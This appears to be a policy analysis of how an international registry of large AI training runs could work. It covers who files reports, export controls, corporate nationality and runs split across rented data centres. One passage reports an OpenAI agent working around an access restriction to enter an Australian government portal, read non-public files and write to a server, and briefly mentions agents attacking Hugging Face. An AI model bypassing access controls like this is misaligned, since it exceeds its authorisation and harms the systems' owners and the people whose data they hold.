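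This objection is serious, and it applies mainly to direct filing by companies, because a government that files the report itself can round a figure or leave out a site. A period for the government to review the company's filing would answer much of it. In the Euratom timetable, the run starts on 1 February 2028 and notice is due by 20 January. If the home state had five working days to object, the agency would receive the notice by the end of 27 January and have two working days left before the start. The treaty would have to treat silence as consent, or a slow office could block a filing by doing nothing.

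Governments also worry about foreign staff reading the reports, but that would happen whether companies or governments sent them. An agency analyst from a rival country could see from a year of American notices how quickly the American industry was advancing. The IAEA's standard terms give a state 30 days to accept or refuse a proposed inspector. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors. States could have a similar right to refuse staff who would read their companies' filings. But somebody still has to compare figures across countries, so a state that refused everyone would have to answer to the other members.

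### Export controls on technical data

American export rules cover technical information and software as well as goods. An engineer in California can break them by showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office. A developer might therefore need a licence to send its training code to an agency abroad, though a FLOP estimate and a start date probably would not count as controlled technology. This makes the objection weak against a short notice like the EU's, but much stronger against reporting the code and data that Scher and colleagues want.

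The United States has already dealt with this problem in other fields. Its export regulations contain a standing licence exception for items sent to the IAEA and Euratom for safeguards, and another for inspections by the OPCW. The Commerce Department could write a similar one for an AI registry. Defining the exception by purpose would be better than listing items, because the controls on AI keep changing. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models, and the Trump administration abandoned it within months.

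In China, a company that wants to send "important data" abroad must first pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration. The rules allow 45 working days for this, with extensions, so a training run could be well under way before the company's report left the country. The government could avoid the delay by approving the registry's standard form in advance and assessing only unusual attachments.

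### Orders from an unelected body

Kratsios wants elected representatives to make the rules for American companies. Reporting directly to an international agency is consistent with that if Congress passes the reporting law and an American regulator punishes companies that break it. The agency would be giving companies orders only if it could also change the reporting threshold, demand more information or stop a run. Constitutional limits on delegating power to international bodies already make it difficult for the United States to let the agency change the threshold.

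An international agency can have power over training runs even if companies don't report to it directly. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states make the declarations, but the Coalition Technical Body can order a pause in a company's training run. A government worried about foreign orders should look first at the agency's powers. If the treaty let the agency receive notices and ask questions but required every demand to go through the national regulator, companies could report directly without taking instructions from abroad.

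### Companies with a diplomatic role

Governments also worry that companies could take on a diplomatic role. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly that power was moving from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals", according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. A developer in regular contact with an international agency might lobby it about the reporting threshold, or cite a favourable finding in a dispute with its own government.

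Filing a report doesn't give a company a say in the rules. Nuclear operators, for example, report to Euratom every month but have no vote on its regulations. Companies can also gain influence in other ways, since Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council without a treaty or a registry. Still, an agency could become too close to the few developers it deals with. The treaty could allow only governments to negotiate rules and require the company to send its home state a copy of every filing and reply.

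Unless the US government receives copies of companies' reports, the agency could know more about American training runs than the government does, since no general federal law requires developers to report them. The UK's Foreign Secretary told the Security Council that governments "must have the visibility" to understand what AI companies are doing (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Reports sent only to the agency would not give governments that visibility.

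### Two countries with most to disclose

At a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, nearly all the reports would come from American and Chinese companies. Dozens of other members could help run the registry while disclosing nothing. If governments reported instead, this imbalance would remain, but Washington and Beijing could decide how much detail the other members received.

Lowering the threshold would bring in more countries, but also many reports on less important runs. Making reporting reciprocal might work better. The treaty could take effect only once both the United States and China had joined, with the same first filing date for their companies. Each country would then learn something about its main rival in return for what it disclosed. This wouldn't satisfy a government that believed it was far ahead and preferred to keep its progress secret, and Trump told the UN that the United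 States was leading China "by a lot".

### The case from countries without a frontier developer

Countries without frontier developers have little to disclose, but models trained elsewhere can still cause trouble there. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching health spending worked around an access restriction and entered an Australian government portal. It accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*.

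OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, during a review prompted partly by its agents' July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing a public inbox, as FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports. Services Australia, which runs the portal, alerted the national cyber security centre five days later. In New York on 23 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, after complaining to Altman about the delay. Altman admitted that the company had not done enough.

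Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, said the incident had a relatively small effect but was very serious, according to JawaPos's *Albanese Ungkap Agen AI OpenAI Akses Portal Medicare Australia Tanpa Izin* (2026). The government set up a task force to examine the legal consequences, including who is responsible when an agent does something its developer did not intend.

No reporting system could have warned Australia in June, because OpenAI did not yet know. But after its discovery in August, the company took between 10 and 40 days to send its email. A duty to notify an international agency at once, like Euratom's special report, could have removed most of that delay. A training-run declaration alone would not have helped much, since it describes a planned computation and does not cover what the model later does.

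If OpenAI had needed to report through the US government, Australia would have depended on American officials to pass the news on. They might have done so quickly, or waited for the result of an investigation or a better diplomatic moment. Australia therefore has good reason to want a channel that another government can't block. The case also supports having a national office with a known address, because the warning took five days to get from a public inbox to the people who could investigate it.

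Support from these countries is weaker evidence that direct filing would be acceptable, because they have little to lose. Australia, for example, would gain information about American models and give up almost nothing. It might be less enthusiastic about a duty that exposed its own most valuable companies.

### Four ways to keep the home state involved

The home state can take part in direct filing without becoming the author of the report. Each way of arranging this has a cost.

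| Remedy | Objections it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review period before the agency receives the filing | Sensitive information, export controls | Less time for the agency to ask questions before the run |
| Veto on listed security grounds | Sensitive information, foreign staff | Gaps in the registry |
| Copy to the home state | Companies' diplomatic role, a government that knows less than the agency | Another office that could leak the data, and no power to stop a harmful disclosure |
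| Filing through a national window | Sensitive information, orders from an unelected body, companies' diplomatic role | Delay, and a chance for officials to hold back an embarrassing report |

A company stays in charge of its report if the national window only checks the sender's identity and issues a code, as the Federal Aviation Administration's entry point to the aircraft registry does. But if the office can edit the contents, direct filing becomes something close to a state declaration.

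### How the patent treaty handles security checks

International patent filing already combines private applications with national security screening. The Patent Cooperation Treaty of 1970 has more than 150 members, including the United States and China. It lets an inventor seek protection in several countries by filing one international application, either with a national patent office or directly with the International Bureau of the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and trademarks.

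Suppose an American company first applies for a patent at home on 1 March 2026. It has until 1 March 2027 to make an international application based on that filing. If it applies through the US patent office, the office checks whether secrecy rules apply and then sends the official copy to Geneva. The copy should arrive by 1 April 2027, 13 months after the first application. If it hasn't arrived by 1 May, the International Bureau notifies the company, which can ask the patent office for a certified copy and send it to Geneva itself. The office can refuse to provide that copy only on narrow grounds, including national security.

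The company can also file directly with the International Bureau in Geneva, but American law still applies. It needs a licence to file abroad for an invention made in the United States, unless six months have passed since it applied at home and no secrecy order is in force. Filing abroad without permission can cost the company its American patent, and a deliberate violation can lead to two years in prison. The International Bureau does not carry out the security review or punish violations. China also requires a confidentiality examination before anyone files abroad for an invention made there.

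An AI treaty could copy several parts of this arrangement. The home state would screen filings under its own law and punish companies that bypassed the screening. The international body would know when an expected document was missing, and the company could send its own copy if the home state's office was merely slow. The deadlines would have to be far shorter, because a 100-day training run would end long before a 13-month limit expired.

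Patent applicants also have a strong reason to file because they want the patent. A developer gets no comparable benefit from a registry and might welcome a government veto. The treaty therefore couldn't rely on companies to challenge a government's weak security claim.

### What a veto costs in completeness

The US patent office receives roughly 600,000 applications a year and typically imposes fewer than 200 new secrecy orders. The international patent system can leave out those inventions with little harm, but a registry of training runs needs to be complete, and the runs a government most wanted to hide could be the largest.

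If companies carried out 20 reportable runs in a year, 18 of 10^26 FLOP and two of 10^27, and governments vetoed notice of the two largest, the registry would still list 90% of the runs. But the listed runs would account for only 1.8 × 10^27 of the 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP used, so more than half of the computing would be missing. If the agency later found signs of a large undeclared run, it would not know whether a company had hidden it or a government had vetoed the notice. An official could also falsely claim a veto afterwards to protect the company.

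A narrower veto would let a government withhold the details of a run but not its existence. The agency would receive a short notice with the developer's name, the month, a broad size range and the government's security grounds for withholding the rest. Permitted grounds might include the need to keep secret the location of a secure site or the measures that protect a model from theft. The agency could not check the exact FLOP figure, but it could count the withheld runs and ask a country that used the veto often to explain why.

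Article 27(8) of the patent treaty lets states take measures they consider necessary for national security, and lets them restrict filings by their own residents to protect their "general economic interests". A government could invoke these grounds for almost any frontier model, so an AI treaty that borrowed the whole clause would make reporting close to voluntary.

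## Which country answers for a multinational developer?

A review period or veto for the home state works only if everyone agrees which state that is. State declarations depend on the same agreement, because each government has to know which companies to declare for. A multinational group can be incorporated in one country, run from another and do its research in several more. International law has rules on the nationality of companies, but they mostly determine which government may complain when a foreign state mistreats a company.

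### Three tests of corporate nationality

An incorporation test assigns a company to the country under whose law it was formed. A headquarters test assigns it to the country where its top managers run it, and a control test assigns it to the home country of whoever holds enough shares or votes to direct it.

The leading case is *Barcelona Traction*, which the International Court of Justice (1970) decided by fifteen votes to one. The company had an electricity business in Spain but was incorporated in Canada and had its registered office in Toronto. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, Canada protested on its behalf for several years and then stopped. Belgium sued Spain, arguing that Belgians owned 88% of the shares. The Court rejected the claim because only Canada, as the company's national state, could bring it. The judges feared that if every shareholder's government could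 sue, competing claims would cause confusion, since shares are widely scattered and often change hands.

The Court applied the traditional rule that a company has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office. But nobody in the case disputed that the company was Canadian, and it had kept its accounts and share register in Canada for more than 50 years, so the Court did not have to decide which state could act for a company that is registered in one country and does all its real business in another.

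Article 9 of the UN International Law Commission's *2006 Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (Centre for International Law, 2006) normally gives a company the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. Another state becomes the state of nationality only if foreigners control the company, it has no substantial business where it is incorporated, and its management and financial control are both in that other state. If management is in one country and financial control in another, the company keeps the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, according to the commission's commentary, published by the United Nations. That way only one state at a time can bring a claim. The draft articles are not a binding treaty.

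These rules are a poor fit for a reporting duty because they let a government choose whether to protect its companies. Canada could drop the case without giving reasons. If a government could also decline to declare a training run, the registry would have a gap. States can write their own test for which country answers for a developer into an AI treaty, because under Article 17 the draft gives way to special rules that states agree among themselves.

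### How the tests apply to AI companies

| Company | Incorporation | Headquarters | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent | United States | United States | United States |
| DeepMind Technologies, Alphabet's research subsidiary | United Kingdom | United Kingdom | United States |
| Alibaba Group Holding, which develops the Qwen models | Cayman Islands | China | Unclear: investors in many countries own the shares, but a group of senior managers nominates most directors |
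| SB OAI Japan, a joint venture of OpenAI and SoftBank | Japan | Japan | Half American, half Japanese |

If researchers in London direct a training run for Google, Britain could declare it because a British company is doing the work, and the United States could declare it because an American company owns the British one.

Alibaba is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, a British territory whose foreign relations Britain conducts. If Britain extended the treaty to the islands, it could have to answer for a Chinese developer's training runs under a pure incorporation test. Article 9 would probably treat Alibaba as Chinese, but a lawyer could dispute whether a company with shareholders worldwide is "controlled" by nationals of any one state.

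SB OAI Japan was set up to sell AI services to Japanese businesses, so it may never carry out a reportable run. If it did, Japan would have the best claim under the first two tests, but the control test would not identify a country.

### Double entries, gaps and relocation

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the phrase "any entity within its jurisdiction", which Britain and the United States could both read as covering a training run of 10^26 FLOP at DeepMind. If both declared it, the registry would count the run twice and show 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Analysts could spot the duplicate if both entries named the company and gave the same start date, but this would be harder if one government had rounded the figure and withheld the site.

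A gap in reporting is worse. Britain might assume that the United States declares everything Alphabet's subsidiaries do, while the United States counts only companies incorporated there. A training run by a British subsidiary would then go unreported, though each government could honestly defend its declaration as complete.

A group might also move a subsidiary to a country that checks reports less carefully. The subsidiary could keep the same owner, code and rented computers while another government became responsible for declaring its runs. Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. No reporting duty prompted the move, but it shows how quickly a young company with few physical assets can change countries. The original country may still claim authority over the company. When Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, China's commerce ministry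 said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports.

### One tax report for the whole group

Tax authorities have had a similar problem with multinational companies. The OECD and the G20 agreed on a system in which a group with annual revenue of at least €750 million reports its revenue, profits, taxes and employees in each country where it operates. The group's ultimate parent company files one report with its own tax authority, which sends it to the authorities in the other countries.

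Suppose a German group's financial year ends on 31 December 2026. Its parent would typically file the country-by-country report by the end of 2027, and tax authorities in the other countries would receive it by about the end of March 2028. The group's subsidiaries in those countries do not have to file it again. According to the OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024), a group that complies with the revenue threshold in its parent's country should not face local filing elsewhere merely because exchange rates have made another country's threshold lower.

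A country may demand the report from a local subsidiary in only three cases. The first, as the accounting firm EY explains in a summary of the rules, is that the parent has no duty to file at home. Tax Research UK's *OECD fails to deliver country by country reporting* (2015) quotes OECD text giving the other two, which are that the two countries have not agreed in time to exchange reports, or that the exchange has failed in practice. The group can avoid several local filings by appointing one subsidiary as a substitute parent, which files for the whole group.

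The OECD does not want tax authorities to exchange locally filed reports automatically, because several versions of one group's report could overwhelm and confuse them. It also encourages countries to set the deadline for local filing at least 12 months after the year ends. By then, the parent's country may have fixed the problem that made local filing necessary.

Some countries depart from the standard rules. Viet Nam, for example, requires a local subsidiary to obtain a copy of the report its parent must file at home and hand it over on request, according to the OECD's *Country-specific information on Country-by-Country reporting implementation*. An AI treaty could give subsidiaries a similar duty as a check on the parent's home government.

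Joint ventures are a weak point because the tax report follows the group's accounts. A partner that adds the venture's figures to its own includes the venture in its report, while a partner that records only the value of its stake leaves it out. A venture can therefore appear in both partners' reports, in one or in neither. Some accounting rules let each partner include only its share. That works for profits, but if two partners each counted half of a 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP training run, both would report 8 × 10^25 FLOP, below a threshold of 10^26.

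### Somebody local to answer for the company

Euratom deals with foreign owners more simply. Under Article 41 of the European Commission's safeguards regulation, if someone outside the Community controls a nuclear installation, its local management must fulfil every duty in the regulation. Inspectors don't have to work out who owns the plant, and they can punish the people who run it.

This works because the managers of a fuel plant have the uranium on site. The managers of an AI subsidiary may know much less about a training run directed by staff in several countries. If the subsidiary supplied 30% of the computing, its managers could accurately report 3 × 10^25 FLOP without knowing that the full run was 10^26. A treaty that copied Article 41 would also have to require the parent company to tell its subsidiary the total. The location of the computers raises separate questions, especially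 if the developer rents them.

The EU's AI Act covers developers that have no European office. Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose model on the market there. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The representative checks that the developer has prepared its technical documents, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

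The developer itself must still notify the Commission of a very large model and pay any fine. A representative gives the regulator an address and someone to question, but may have few assets and no access to the developer's computers.

### A default rule for AI groups

A treaty could combine these methods in one order of responsibility:

1. The ultimate parent's home state declares every reportable run by the group, wherever it takes place.
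2. If that state has not joined the treaty or has no reporting law in force, the group may name one subsidiary in a member state to report for the whole group, and that subsidiary's state makes the declaration.
3. If the group names nobody, each member state declares the runs that subsidiaries incorporated there carry out or direct. Where two subsidiaries share a run, the state of the one that leads it declares the whole run.
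4. A developer without a subsidiary in any member state must appoint a representative in one of them before it sells its models there. The representative reports the developer's runs, and its state declares them.

The parent's home state would be the state where it is incorporated or, if it has no substantial business there, the state where its top management is based. This rule drops Article 9's questions about who controls the company, which are hard to answer when shares change hands every day. Alibaba would be Chinese, whoever owned its shares. Companies and governments could still argue over what counts as "substantial", so the treaty should define it, for instance as a minimum share of the group's staff.

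A joint venture would belong to the group that fully consolidates it. If no group does, the venture would count as its own parent, and its home state would declare the whole run.

The tax system can wait a year to see whether the parent company's country files, but an AI registry needs notice before a run begins. The international body should therefore publish a list each January of every known developer and the state that declares for it. If two governments disagreed about who should declare, the state on the list would remain responsible until they settled it. It would then be clear which government had failed to make a missing declaration. The list would not cover developers that nobody knows about.

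Under this rule, moving a subsidiary would not change which state answers for the developer as long as the parent's state took part, but moving the parent could. According to the United Nations commentary, a company can normally change nationality only by re-forming in another state, which makes it a new legal person. The treaty should therefore pass any unfinished reporting duties to the new company. *Barcelona Traction* offers some support for disregarding such a change. The International Court of Justice observed that national courts sometimes disregard a company's separate legal identity to stop it from evading its obligations, and accepted that international law could do the same in exceptional cases.

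### A merger in the middle of a run

Suppose a British developer begins a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 February 2028, and Britain declares it in advance. An American company buys the developer on 1 April, when the run has used 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Both countries have joined the treaty, and the reporting threshold is 10^26 FLOP.

If Britain's reporting duty ended with the sale and the United States counted only the computation done afterwards, the remaining 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP would be below the American threshold. Nobody would have to report the final size of the run, or report an extension if the new owner trained for another month.

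The tax rules allow such gaps. If one group buys another on 30 June, the acquired group may not have to report on the first half of the year, depending on whether it must prepare accounts for that period. If the acquired group files nothing, the OECD asks the buyer to say so in its own report. Under the OECD's guidance, groups also do not adjust the previous year's revenue for a merger. Two groups with revenues of €500 million each would therefore both stay exempt for the year they merged, although their combined revenue is well above the threshold.

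An AI treaty should count the whole training run, regardless of who owns the developer. If an American company bought a British developer during a run, Britain would remain responsible until the run ended, unless the United States agreed in writing to take over. Britain could still enforce the reporting duty against the British subsidiary. The buyer would need that American agreement before moving the work and staff to California mid-run. Its next report should also list any undeclared earlier runs by the acquired company, as the tax rules require for missing reports.

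### A parent in a country that stays out

Suppose the United States does not join but Britain does, and an American developer has a British subsidiary. The group could name that subsidiary as its substitute and report everything through it. The group would then not have to file separately in every member country where it has a subsidiary. But it might refuse, or the US government might forbid it to send information abroad about its American runs.

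Britain would then declare only the runs that the British subsidiary carries out or directs. It could demand details of the parent's other runs, but the subsidiary's managers can't hand over what the parent won't give them. A representative would not fill this gap, because only developers without a subsidiary in a member state have to appoint one. The treaty should extend that requirement to any developer that refuses to report for its whole group. Even then, a run in Texas that produced a model for internal use would not appear in the registry, and no rule about corporate nationality can make a non-member declare its companies' runs.

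The fallback might have to work for years even if the United States later joined. In the tax system, the OECD calculated that a country that ratified the relevant convention in September 2019 could wait until March 2023 for its first reports. Countries that made an extra declaration could exchange reports from March 2020. An AI treaty should set the date of a new member's first declaration in advance and keep the fallback in place until then.

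### What direct filing changes

If companies filed directly, the ultimate parent could send one report to the international body, and nobody would first have to decide which government should report its runs. Most double entries would disappear, and so would the gaps that arise when each government leaves it to the other to report a run. The treaty would still need a rule for joint ventures, but only to settle which company signs the report.

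Which country is responsible also matters when a company doesn't file a report. An international agency that can't fine companies itself has to ask a state to act, and Britain and the United States could each say that the other should punish DeepMind.

Although each run should have exactly one registry entry, several states can have the power to punish a failure to report it, provided they agree not to fine the company twice. The treaty could therefore require every member state where the group has a company to hold that company responsible if the parent fails to file. A dispute over which state should act may then delay a fine. If governments had to declare runs instead, a dispute before the run over which government should declare it could keep the run out of the registry altogether.

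## Which country should declare a run trained in rented data centres abroad?

A frontier developer can train on computers rented from a cloud company, often in another country and sometimes in several at once. The developer's home country, the countries hosting the data centres and the cloud company's home country could then all claim the right to declare the run, or each could leave it to the others.

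### Who takes part in a rented run

A training run in a rented data centre usually involves a developer, a cloud company, the data centre's owner and a host state, each of which sees a different part of the work.

| Party | What it can normally see | What it normally can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, the data, every site and the total FLOP | Very little about its own run |
| Cloud company | The customer's account, the chips and hours it rents, network traffic at the company's own sites | The model's size, or work at other cloud companies |
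| Data-centre owner | Its tenant, power use, people entering the building | Who rents the chips from the tenant |
| Host state | Building permits, grid connections, chip imports | The customers and their purpose, unless the law requires reports |

A host state can use the law to learn more about the data centres on its territory. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia could use those figures to work out how much computing a site can do, but not which developer is using it.

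### How far apart the sites can be

Several sites can share a run if each trains a copy of the same model on different data and they regularly combine their corrections to keep the copies the same. Distance alone adds little delay, because a signal in optical fibre covers 1,000 km in about 5 milliseconds and a training step on a large model takes seconds. The volume of data is a bigger problem. For a model with a trillion parameters, the corrections come to 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which takes at least 1.6 seconds to send over a link of 10 terabits per second. Developers can install faster links or combine the corrections less often. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets sites work alone for hundreds of steps at a time.

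In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked AI data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,100 km apart, to work on the same training jobs. A month earlier, Epoch AI had judged that a 10-gigawatt training run could feasibly be spread over about two dozen sites, on a network thousands of kilometres long.

Runs spread across continents have been far smaller. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers in the United States, Europe and Asia. By the standard formula (6 × parameters × tokens), that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. So neighbouring countries could plausibly share a frontier run today, but there is less evidence that countries on different continents could.

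### One run in three countries

Suppose a Canadian developer plans a 100-day run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and a treaty sets the reporting threshold at 10^26. At the chip speed and 40% utilisation used earlier, the developer needs about 69,000 H100s. It rents them at three sites a few hundred kilometres apart.

| Host state | Share of the run (FLOP) | H100s | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.9 × 10^26 | 26,000 | American |
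| Sweden | 0.8 × 10^26 | 23,000 | The same American company |
| Finland | 0.7 × 10^26 | 20,000 | Dutch |

If each host state counts only the computing on its own soil, all three shares fall below the threshold and nobody declares the run, though no government has broken the treaty. The developer may have split the work because no single site had enough power, but a company could also do this to avoid reporting. It would have to split a run of 10^27 FLOP across eleven countries to hide it this way.

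A lower threshold for host states would not solve the problem by itself. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Norway, Sweden and Finland would all report, but the registry would show three medium-sized runs with nothing to connect them.

Under a home-state rule, Canada declares the full 2.4 × 10^26 operations. It can compel the developer to supply the total, because the company is subject to Canadian law. But Canadian officials have no right to enter the Norwegian site and would have to rely on the developer's account of what happened there.

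If the cloud company's home state is responsible, the United States declares 1.7 × 10^26 for the Norwegian and Swedish sites. The Netherlands declares nothing because it is responsible only for the 0.7 × 10^26 in Finland. If the developer had rented from a third company in Sweden, the whole run would again have gone unreported.

If the country with the largest share must declare the run, the duty falls on Norway. Its officials can see only the 0.9 × 10^26 done there, so unless the developer tells them, they don't know that the run is reportable or that Norway has the largest share. The shares can also change. If a fault in Norway moved 0.1 × 10^26 of the work to Sweden, Sweden would end up with the largest share after Norway had already filed the declaration. A developer could also choose which country declares the run by putting slightly more of the work in that country.

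Finally, the developer could report the run directly to the international body. No government would then vouch for the developer's figure, and the host states might not know about the run.

| Rule | Who files | FLOP in the registry | What it misses | What it could count twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each host state counts its own soil | Nobody | 0 | The whole run | Nothing |
| Developer's home state | Canada | 2.4 × 10^26 | Nothing, if the developer gives Canada the full figure | Nothing, if every state uses this rule |
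| Cloud company's home state | United States | 1.7 × 10^26 | The Finnish share | Chips that one cloud company sublets from another |
| Site with the largest share | Norway | 2.4 × 10^26 | Nothing, if the developer tells Norway about the other sites | The whole run, if Norway and Sweden both claim the largest share |
| Developer files | The developer | 2.4 × 10^26 | Nothing, if the developer is honest | Nothing, if no state also declares it |

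Double counting would be worst if countries followed different rules. If Canada followed the home-state rule and the United States followed the cloud-company rule, the registry would show 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP for a run of 2.4 × 10^26.

The home-state rule works best for state declarations because the developer knows the run's total compute, and its home government has the most power over it. The registry could link the sites by issuing a number for each planned run. The developer would give that number to every cloud company it rents from, and the host states would include it when they reported their shares of the run. The registry would then have one entry for the run, with a record for each site attached.

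### Refinement in a fourth country

A month after the run ends, the developer refines the model in Japan, using another 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP on chips rented from a Japanese company. Refinement is easier to move than pre-training because in reinforcement learning, a common method, many computers generate answers separately and exchange data less often. In 2025 Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to refine a 32-billion-parameter model on computers scattered around the world.

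If the treaty counts each process as a separate run, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, the work in Japan is below the threshold and nobody has to report it under any of the rules. If the treaty follows the European Commission and adds up all of a company's work on one model, the total becomes 3 × 10^26. Canada or the developer can then simply amend the original declaration. Under the largest-share rule, Norway would have to report work done in Japan after its own part had ended, and if the refinement had used 10^26, Japan would have had to take over the declaration.

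Another company might do the refining, especially if the developer has published the model's parameters. The Commission's guidelines generally treat the refining company as responsible for a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original computing. Here, the refining takes 0.6 × 10^26 operations, a quarter of the original run, so a Japanese company that did it would not have to notify the Commission. A registry of runs should be stricter and require the refining company's home state to report any refinement that is itself above the threshold.

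### Chinese developers and chips abroad

Most known disputes over rented chips concern Chinese companies, which American export rules prevent from buying the most advanced chips. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia under a contract worth up to $100 million, according to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish report that draws on The Wall Street Journal. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which exceeds the EU's threshold but not one of 10^26 FLOP.

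A more prominent case concerns Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. On 22 July 2026, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote on X that the company had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". ANI's *Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3* quotes the post. The GB300 is one of Nvidia's most powerful systems. Kratsios didn't say that Moonshot had trained K3 in Thailand. However, Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* attributes a stronger claim to him, that the model was almost certainly trained on chips smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand.

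The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded" and that Moonshot did not immediately respond. Liu (2026) reports in *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* that Moonshot has denied a separate accusation that it trained its own models on the outputs of American ones. The quoted part of Kratsios's post gives no site, dates or number of chips, so it doesn't establish that a reportable run took place in Thailand.

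In November, Bloomberg reported on documents that showed Moonshot renting 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). If the documents are accurate, China would be both the company's home state and the servers' host state, so a rule based on either would make China responsible for declaring a run on those servers.

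These disputes show that the home-state rule can give a country reason to make an incomplete declaration. If Moonshot did train a large model in Thailand, China would have to name the site, and Washington could use that information to cut off the supply of chips. China would therefore have good reason to leave the site out. A treaty could forbid members to use declarations to enforce export controls, but the United States might refuse. It would be easier to negotiate a rule that lets a country declare the total to everyone and the sites only to the international body.

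### What the United States requires of those who rent out chips

For years, American officials did not treat renting out computing power as an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control this kind of remote access (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November (ABP Live, *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*).

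The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then acted without it, through an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know that it will give certain customers more than a set amount of computing power. Those customers are companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips.

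The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' peak speed. That equals 758 H100s, by the count in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The limit applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers", including sites that share work over digital networks, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the limit by spreading its work over several connected sites, unlike the Canadian developer under the host-state rule.

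BIS expects a chip seller to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls each customer, and to be able to show BIS those checks. If the data centre won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

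The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports that list the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination and the number of chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland &amp; Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates need a licence, except for certain approved entities.

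The bureau may not have the authority for all of this, so a company could challenge the rule in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had supported the bill in Congress, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, so a Chinese developer could rent chips in Texas without anyone needing a licence.

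The United States also does not generally require cloud companies to identify the developers of large models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The Biden administration left office without finishing that rule. In January 2026 the United States introduced a narrower requirement for chips that it licenses for sale to China. The recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

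### Cloud companies as a third source

Billing records would be a valuable check, because a false record could cost a cloud company money or conflict with its accounts. The records could also reveal a customer that had told no government about its run.

Billing records are a poor measure of FLOP, however. The 26,000 H100s in Norway could perform at most 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Training usually achieves 20% to 60% of that peak, so the bill is consistent with anything from about 0.45 to 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP. The cloud company can confirm that 0.9 × 10^26 is plausible, but it can't tell from the bill whether the share was above or below the threshold. It may not even know that the customer was training a model. Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring chips by establishing whether they are training new models or running existing ones, which billing records alone can't show.

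Cloud companies should therefore report rented capacity and leave the FLOP estimate to the developer. The American limit would be a sensitive trigger, since even the Finnish site, the smallest in the example, has about 26 times the capacity that requires a licence for a Chinese customer. A registry could set its trigger higher, at about 3,000 H100s rented to one customer for a month or more. All three sites would be well above that, although none of them reaches 10^26 FLOP. The drawback would be many reports about customers who only run finished models.

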